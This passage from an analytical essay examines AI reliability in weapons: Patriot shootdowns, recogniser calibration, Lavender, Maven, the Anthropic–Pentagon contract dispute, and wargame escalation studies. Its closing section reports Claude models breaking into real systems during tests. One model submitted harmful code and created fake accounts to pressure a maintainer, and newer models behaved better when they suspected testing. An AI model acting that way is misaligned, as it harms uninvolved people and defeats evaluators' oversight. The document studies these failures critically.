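### Whether the fixes worked

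Defenders of automated weapons can reply that the Army learned from these accidents. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems behind the shootdowns had been corrected in the system and the training. The Pentagon also has approval rules meant to reduce the risk of such errors. Hawley, who knows the Patriot better, was less satisfied a year later. He credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and teaching operators to question its classifications. But he reported that training was not much longer than before, and that the same kinds of incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

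The most effective fix was to stop the Patriots from firing. After White's death, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, so the lack of further shootdowns is little evidence that the other fixes worked. Scharre is right that people were useful because they could halt the system after it went wrong, and a Patriot that nobody could stop might have hit many more aircraft. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq fired no more of them.

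Similar accidents have since happened with other systems. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea after its crew took them for missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the missile fired at the other jet missed by one or two plane lengths. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, but people on board believed both were working. The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

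CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti forces had shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that all six crew members had survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats this as a warning about software in weapons and says a Patriot is generally suspected. It also cites a report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, in which case the Patriot's software was not involved.

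The Gettysburg accident suggests that armed forces can know about a weakness for decades and still not fix it everywhere. Patriots seem manageable when there are few missiles and commanders have time to fire slowly. Hawley accepts that firing slowly won't work against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that operators can't keep up. Commanders must then choose between automatic fire, which puts friendly aircraft at risk, and letting some missiles through.

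## Learned targeting in tests and in war: the US Air Force, Ukraine and Gaza

A trained recogniser can learn differences between objects that a programmer would never think to write down, but it may lose this advantage when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, gave an example in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser had performed well in ideal conditions, but on data from a different sensor it was right perhaps 25% of the time while reporting about 90% confidence.

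### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

The first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and the second looked for several from almost directly overhead. Simpson's figures are rough, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, they don't show which change made the system perform worse.

Engineers call a recogniser well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. They often measure this by sorting test answers into groups with similar confidence. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ of correct answers, then:

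calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

If all the Air Force program's answers were close to 90% confident, its calibration error was about 0.65, where zero is perfect.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A recogniser that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be poor but perfectly calibrated. A weapon set to fire only above 80% confidence would never fire based on that recogniser's answers. The same setting would have accepted the Air Force program's answers, which had confidence scores near 90%, and about three in four of them would have been wrong.

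Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax formula. In the earlier example, with raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for neither, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in "tank" from 84% to 63%. But developers choose the constant by checking the model's answers on labelled pictures, and pictures from the old angle would have given the Air Force no reason to choose a larger one.

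Simpson blamed the people who supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm. That is partly fair, but nobody chose the wrong answers, and the confidence score did not show that they were wrong. This is probably the clearest published military example of premises 1 and 2. The testing also worked, since the Air Force found the fault in an experiment, but only because it had pictures from the second sensor and knew what was in them. Defense One points out that armed forces often have plenty of data of one kind, such as overhead imagery, and very little of any other. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones, although these may leave out anything nobody thought to simulate.

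An opponent can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts an exercise in Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA. According to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a sensor was trained for a week to identify Marines, who then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it for 300 yards, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another held branches and pretended to be a tree. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the machine detected none of the eight Marines.

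The danger of missing a person depends on how designers use the detector's output. These errors would have protected the Marines from a weapon that attacks the people it detects. But a weapon that uses the same detector to hold fire when civilians are near could miss a child crouching under a blanket and kill them.

Both tests are now old, and recognisers have improved a great deal since. Newer figures still show that conditions strongly affect accuracy. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, the American military's main AI targeting software. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, but less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts identified 84% correctly. These figures may also be out of date.

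In its 2025 DASH-2 exercise, the Air Force tested AI on a later step, choosing aircraft and weapons to attack a given set of targets. The software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That figure compares the time per plan. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, or 320 seconds each, and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, or 0.8 seconds each.

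Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, whose team ran the exercises, described the errors as subtle, so they are harder for a reviewer to catch than absurd ones. If checking each plan takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves.

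### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator just before impact. Ukrainian and Russian developers have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this software to 2025 on small Ukrainian quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Some drones also reach the target area without satellite navigation. They compare the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

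In the simplest kind of terminal guidance, the operator chooses the target by marking it in the video. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers towards it. It locates the target but doesn't choose it, so a drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon as defined here, even if nobody can call it off after the link fails. It becomes one if it also has a trained recogniser that picks a vehicle or a soldier to attack without human approval. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* described most current systems as having "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. The test near Chasiv Yar that Kokhanovskyy described would be an exception.

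Following a target is difficult even when a person has chosen it. Suppose a tracker examines 30 frames a second for ten seconds, and in each frame has a one in 1,000 chance of switching to the wrong object and staying there. The chance of it keeping the right target through all 300 frames would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so in about a quarter of attacks it would end up following the wrong object. Smoke and bumpy ground make a switch more likely.

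Something like this may have happened to a Russian Lancet-3 drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which the drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The video doesn't show whether the software mistook the debris for the vehicle or something else failed, such as the steering. The Lancet's automatic lock reportedly had other glitches that winter. A Ukrainian pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting that his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

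Published hit rates are mostly estimates by people who support or sell the technology. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit only 30–50% of the time and predicted around 80% with AI, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimates differ mainly for manually flown drones, perhaps because pilots' skill and the strength of jamming vary so much. An improvement seems likely, since a drone that can still steer after losing contact with its pilot should hit more often than one that can't.

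A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the drone chose the right target. A count of successful impacts may include a drone that hit a tractor its software misidentified as a tank. Finding targets seems to be much harder for the software than reaching them. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. At Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies Livingstone interviewed, an operator makes the final decision to strike. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians, but he wants more autonomy and thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

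Air defence is an easier task. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. These interceptors face an easier version of the Patriot's problem because Ukraine's airspace has been closed to civilian flights since 2022. Friendly drones and military aircraft still use it, however.

### Lavender's scores for people in Gaza

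The best-documented use of machine learning to pick out people is Lavender, a program that did not itself fire weapons. Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, an April article for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from information about known members, and looked for people with similar characteristics, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

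Officers approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It was much closer to the Epic sepsis model, because both gave each person a score learned from an institution's own records and someone had to choose the score that would lead to action.

Officers told Abraham that the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after analysts checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were errors. With a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2,500 to 5,000 errors. But many people affiliated with Hamas were not fighters, so the error rate could have been much higher if analysts had counted only fighters as correct.

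The training labels had a similar weakness. A source who had worked with the army's data scientists said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained this way will tend to mark other civil defence workers as operatives, even though nobody labelled them. This error was easy to foresee, and it came from a human decision about labels.

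Another human choice was how high a score someone needed to go on the list. One officer said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the bar, and that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine started to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. The effect can be large even if the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters:

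| Score needed | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12,000 (40%) | 485 (0.05%) | 4% |
| Medium | 18,000 (60%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 10% |
| Low | 24,000 (80%) | 9,700 (1%) | 29% |

Going from the medium to the low setting adds 13,760 people to the list, and 56% of them are civilians. A sample check at the medium setting would have found 90% accuracy but would not have revealed the high share of civilians among the people added at the low setting. An army that later lowers the setting to get more targets needs to repeat the check.

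Some of Lavender's errors probably came from what it had learned, since it also marked people whose communications resembled a militant's, such as relatives and police. Others came from poor intelligence about who was using which phone. In a war people lose phones, borrow them and give them away, so an accurate score for a phone's previous owner could lead to an attack on someone else. War may also have caused a distribution shift, because fleeing civilians often change phones and addresses, which the system could have associated with militants. The officers' accounts don't show how many errors had each cause.

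The human check would have caught few of these errors. One officer told Abraham that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. A man the system had wrongly marked would still be approved as a target. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers described their role as a "rubber stamp". This was automation bias, but it was also army policy, which didn't require them to look at the raw intelligence.

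The Israeli army denied that it used AI to decide who was a militant. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, and said that an analyst had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. Outsiders can't check the officers' anonymous accounts against the army's records, so the error figures in particular remain allegations. But the two versions differ more over how people used the software than over whether it existed. If analysts have only 20 seconds per target and habitually agree with the system, its output can determine nearly every decision even though it is formally just an aid.

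### Maven, old records and the school at Minab

The United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, radar signals and other intelligence in one display. It can rank targets and suggest which unit and weapon to use. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

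On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Many critics immediately suspected that AI was involved. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had checked the target.

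The evidence so far points mainly to bad intelligence. The building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American target records still listed it as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

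Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If they are right, the weapon hit the target somebody had set, which rules out a guidance error. The US government rejected the findings.

People also made choices that left the error in place. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated target data to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that cuts to a civilian protection office had stopped its work updating lists of protected sites. It is unclear whether anyone started the optional procedure for checking the intelligence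 behind a target.

It is less certain whether software contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and software that compares satellite pictures could have flagged its new walls and separate entrance. Klare, however, describes a preliminary military assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if people created the false record and software then copied it onto a list of priorities. In that case, the software would have processed a bad record as designed, rather than misrecognised a building.

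Speed may still have mattered. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a fresh review of each target took an hour, the military would have needed 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers had studied many of these sites in advance, but that helps only if their work was still correct. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. He also thinks AI could help prevent these deaths, but says armed forces rarely ask for tools that do so.

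### Why the lack of reported machine errors proves little

Very little in this public record shows that a learned system killed someone because it behaved in a way nobody foresaw. The Air Force recogniser did behave unexpectedly, but in a test. The Lancet may have too, but it hit debris. Lavender's reported errors are due in large part to labels and thresholds that people chose, and the strike on the school seems to have begun with an old record. Defenders of military AI could reasonably say that, on present evidence, the human decisions around the software have been a bigger problem than its unpredictability.

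But the public would probably not hear about many machine errors if they occurred. Maven's role in a 2019 American raid in the Syrian village of Barisha became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, after which the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told reporters they were farm workers on their way home. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, and a person seems to have decided that it was hostile, but the Pentagon never released its second review of the case.

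Statistics don't settle the matter either. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. But President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before, which could explain the increase without any contribution from software. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, as Shabibi notes for Iraq and Syria, so nobody outside the military can compare them with other strikes.

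Under these conditions, a lack of reported errors is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that serious machine errors have occurred. If secrecy gives such errors a 90% chance of staying hidden, then by Bayes' rule, hearing of none lowers that probability only to 47%. If investigators could see the records and would miss such errors only 10% of the time, hearing of none would lower it to 9%.

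Publishing more would help with systems like Maven and Lavender, which presumably leave records of what they recommended and who approved it. It may not help with small attack drones, because witnesses can't tell whether software or a pilot is in control, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. The explosion also usually destroys the camera and the computer.

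## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over language models in weapons

Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed whether the company could forbid the use of its language model Claude, which American forces used in Maven, in autonomous weapons. A language model is a learned system trained to predict the next word of a text and then to follow instructions. The largest ones run in data centres, so they are badly suited to steering a small drone in the last seconds of its flight. But they could read intelligence reports, choose targets from them and send orders to other machines. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. This assessment is unusual support for the argument from unpredictability because it came from the model's own maker.

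### The contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms gave military users more freedom than commercial customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

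The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to agree, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

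Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and even that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers and would need guardrails that don't exist yet. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

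Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. That knowledge is a good reason to take the claim seriously, but the public statement contains no error rate and no standard that a future model would have to meet.

### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Amodei replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

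The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a usage limit. If so, a commander under attack might need a company's permission to respond. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the usage limits. Still, an army would understandably not want to depend on software under such terms.

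The two sides may not have disagreed much about what Claude should do at the time, but Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract and the Pentagon wanted to keep the decision for itself. DW quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The word "lawful" still leaves room for such weapons, because the US directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and approval but does not ban them.

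### The measures against Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

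At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war against Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

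The Pentagon also cited unpredictability to justify the designation. Michael warned in a memo that the military would have to operate a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might change the model's behaviour during a war. Government lawyers later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

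This is premise 1 applied to a supplier. If nobody can read a model's full rule from its weights, a buyer can't inspect the model to rule out that its maker trained something harmful into it. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon would therefore have the same problem with a competitor's model, and would have to trust that company instead.

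### Two rulings and where things stand

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which covers adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

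Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a broader 2018 law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review designations under that law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing what the government needs, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant subversion and deceit, not a contractor who openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

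On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for use in a weapon.

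Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its work on classified systems off Anthropic's models, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Soldiers on Maven were using newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

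### What other companies agreed to

Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the measures against Anthropic, and added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. Its contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI (2026) lists three "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

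OpenAI relies partly on where the model runs. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, and that OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge devices". A drone is an edge device, and it can't use a model in a data centre once it has lost its radio link. That is a real obstacle, but a model in the cloud could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone while the link worked. The limit would then depend on the safety software detecting what the model's answers were for.

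OpenAI maintained that its contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons, so that a later change in the rules would not loosen the contract's limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. If they are right, the government could widen what OpenAI's models may do in weapons by changing its own policy, without renegotiating the contract.

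Less is public about the other companies' terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The January order applied to every new AI contract, so xAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" when its models went into Maven. Anthropic's refusal probably had little military effect, because the Pentagon had other suppliers within months.

### An argument that better models could answer

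Amodei objects to autonomous weapons because of how AI performs now. If a future model made few enough mistakes and somebody built the missing guardrails, the objection would no longer apply, and he would presumably support some of the weapons. Cummings takes a similar position and proposes certifying weapons that perform better than people.

Arguments of principle still apply when the AI makes fewer errors. Sparrow's argument about responsibility is one example, since a lower error rate doesn't change who is to blame for the errors that remain. Others argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. If so, even a weapon that never hit a civilian would be wrong. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is closer to this kind of argument. He called it "incompatible with democratic values", and better AI would make it more dangerous by letting the government assemble more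 complete records of people's lives.

People who want a strong military can accept the argument that language models are too unreliable for weapons, and tests can settle at least part of it. But the argument holds only while the models are unreliable, so anyone who relies on it alone has to be willing to accept autonomous weapons once the tests come out well. Somebody has to decide when the results are good enough, and Anthropic's contract would have left that decision partly to Anthropic, which also earns money from selling better models.

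A model could also become reliable enough before anyone can show that it is. Premises 1 and 2 are mainly about the difficulty of showing reliability, which a lower error rate doesn't remove. Three studies of simulated wars and two sets of accidents during security tests give some evidence of how predictable language models are outside the tasks their developers intended.

### Language models in simulated wars

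*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. In each game, eight copies of one model each led an invented country. Every simulated day for two weeks, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some games began in a neutral world, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

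They gave each action a score for how much it escalated the conflict:

| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. In the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base, the model most prone to severe actions, produced "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one of them.

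The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, which count two non-violent escalations almost as heavily as one violent one. Different weights could change which model looks most dangerous, but not the fact that some of them launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base's bad results suggest that later training helps, and nobody is likely to put a base model without it in charge of anything.

A list of fixed actions may also push models towards choices they would not have thought of themselves. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) avoided this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a crisis between the United States and China and let five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommend a response in their own words. They then compared the answers using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts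 are in meaning. A model's inconsistency was:

inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of its answers

All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. Part of this variation comes from deliberate randomness. The software divides the model's raw scores for the possible next words by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities with the softmax formula, and draws a word at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the word with the highest score.

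Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't keep its answers consistent when a question is reworded. Suppose a model gives "blockade" a raw score of 2.0 and "negotiate" 1.9. At a temperature of 1, it picks "blockade" in about 52% of runs, and at zero it does so every time. If rewording the question lowers the score for "blockade" to 1.8, the model picks "negotiate" every time at zero. Shrivastava and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity at a temperature of zero. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than random sampling did.

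This matters in war because two officers will describe the same event in different words. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can give a commander advice that depends on who wrote the report. This inconsistency makes the models hard to predict, but it doesn't show that any particular answer was bad. A crisis can have several sensible responses, and human advisers disagree too.

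The models in both studies are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then acted, so it could bluff by announcing one thing and doing another. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

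At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on cities and other strategic targets were rare. No model chose to surrender or give way, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Payne had built in random accidents that could take an action further than the model had chosen, so not all the escalation was deliberate.

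The effect of deadlines is perhaps the most useful result for predicting behaviour. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. When it knew the game would end at a certain turn, it became much more aggressive and won 75% of the time. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called it passive. This supports premise 2, because a change that might look minor to a tester produced very different behaviour.

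### What a simulated choice can show

These results don't mean that a language model with real missiles would use them in 95% of crises. A rate of 20 games in 21 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 99.9%, and that interval applies only to games of the same kind. Payne designed the crises to be severe, and no real cities were at risk. The models may also have written what a character in a thriller would do. Rivera and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which deals more with how wars start than with how countries avoid them.

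Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same games. People in wargames also do things they would probably not do in reality, so without a human comparison it is hard to say whether the models are more warlike than people.

These objections weaken the findings about wording and deadlines less. If rewording a question changes a model's choices in a game, good results with one set of prompts are weak evidence about another set, whether or not the model would make the same choices in a war. However, the studies concern strategy, and picking a tank out of a video is a much narrower task. They are more relevant to a model that advises a headquarters than to one that guides a weapon.

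### Models that attacked real systems

In 2026, models also behaved unexpectedly outside simulations. Companies and government institutes test whether AI can break into computers by giving a model a target inside a closed practice network. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during such tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had left the models connected to the internet.

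People made the initial mistake, as they did with the school in Minab, but the models gave too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and found no attempt to hide what they had done. The cases resemble the distribution shifts in medicine, except that these models could act on their mistake, while an X-ray network in a new hospital only gives a wrong score.

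In a separate case, confusion about the surroundings is a less convincing excuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access. The model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes.

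That gap between answers and actions makes questioning a model an unreliable way to test a weapon. A model might explain the rule of distinction perfectly and still not follow it while carrying out a task. The gap also makes the wargame studies less reliable as forecasts, because a model with real tools could behave better or worse than what it writes in a game suggests.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If *s* is the share of runs in which it suspects one, testers will measure:

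attack rate = *s* × 1% + (1 − *s*) × 10%

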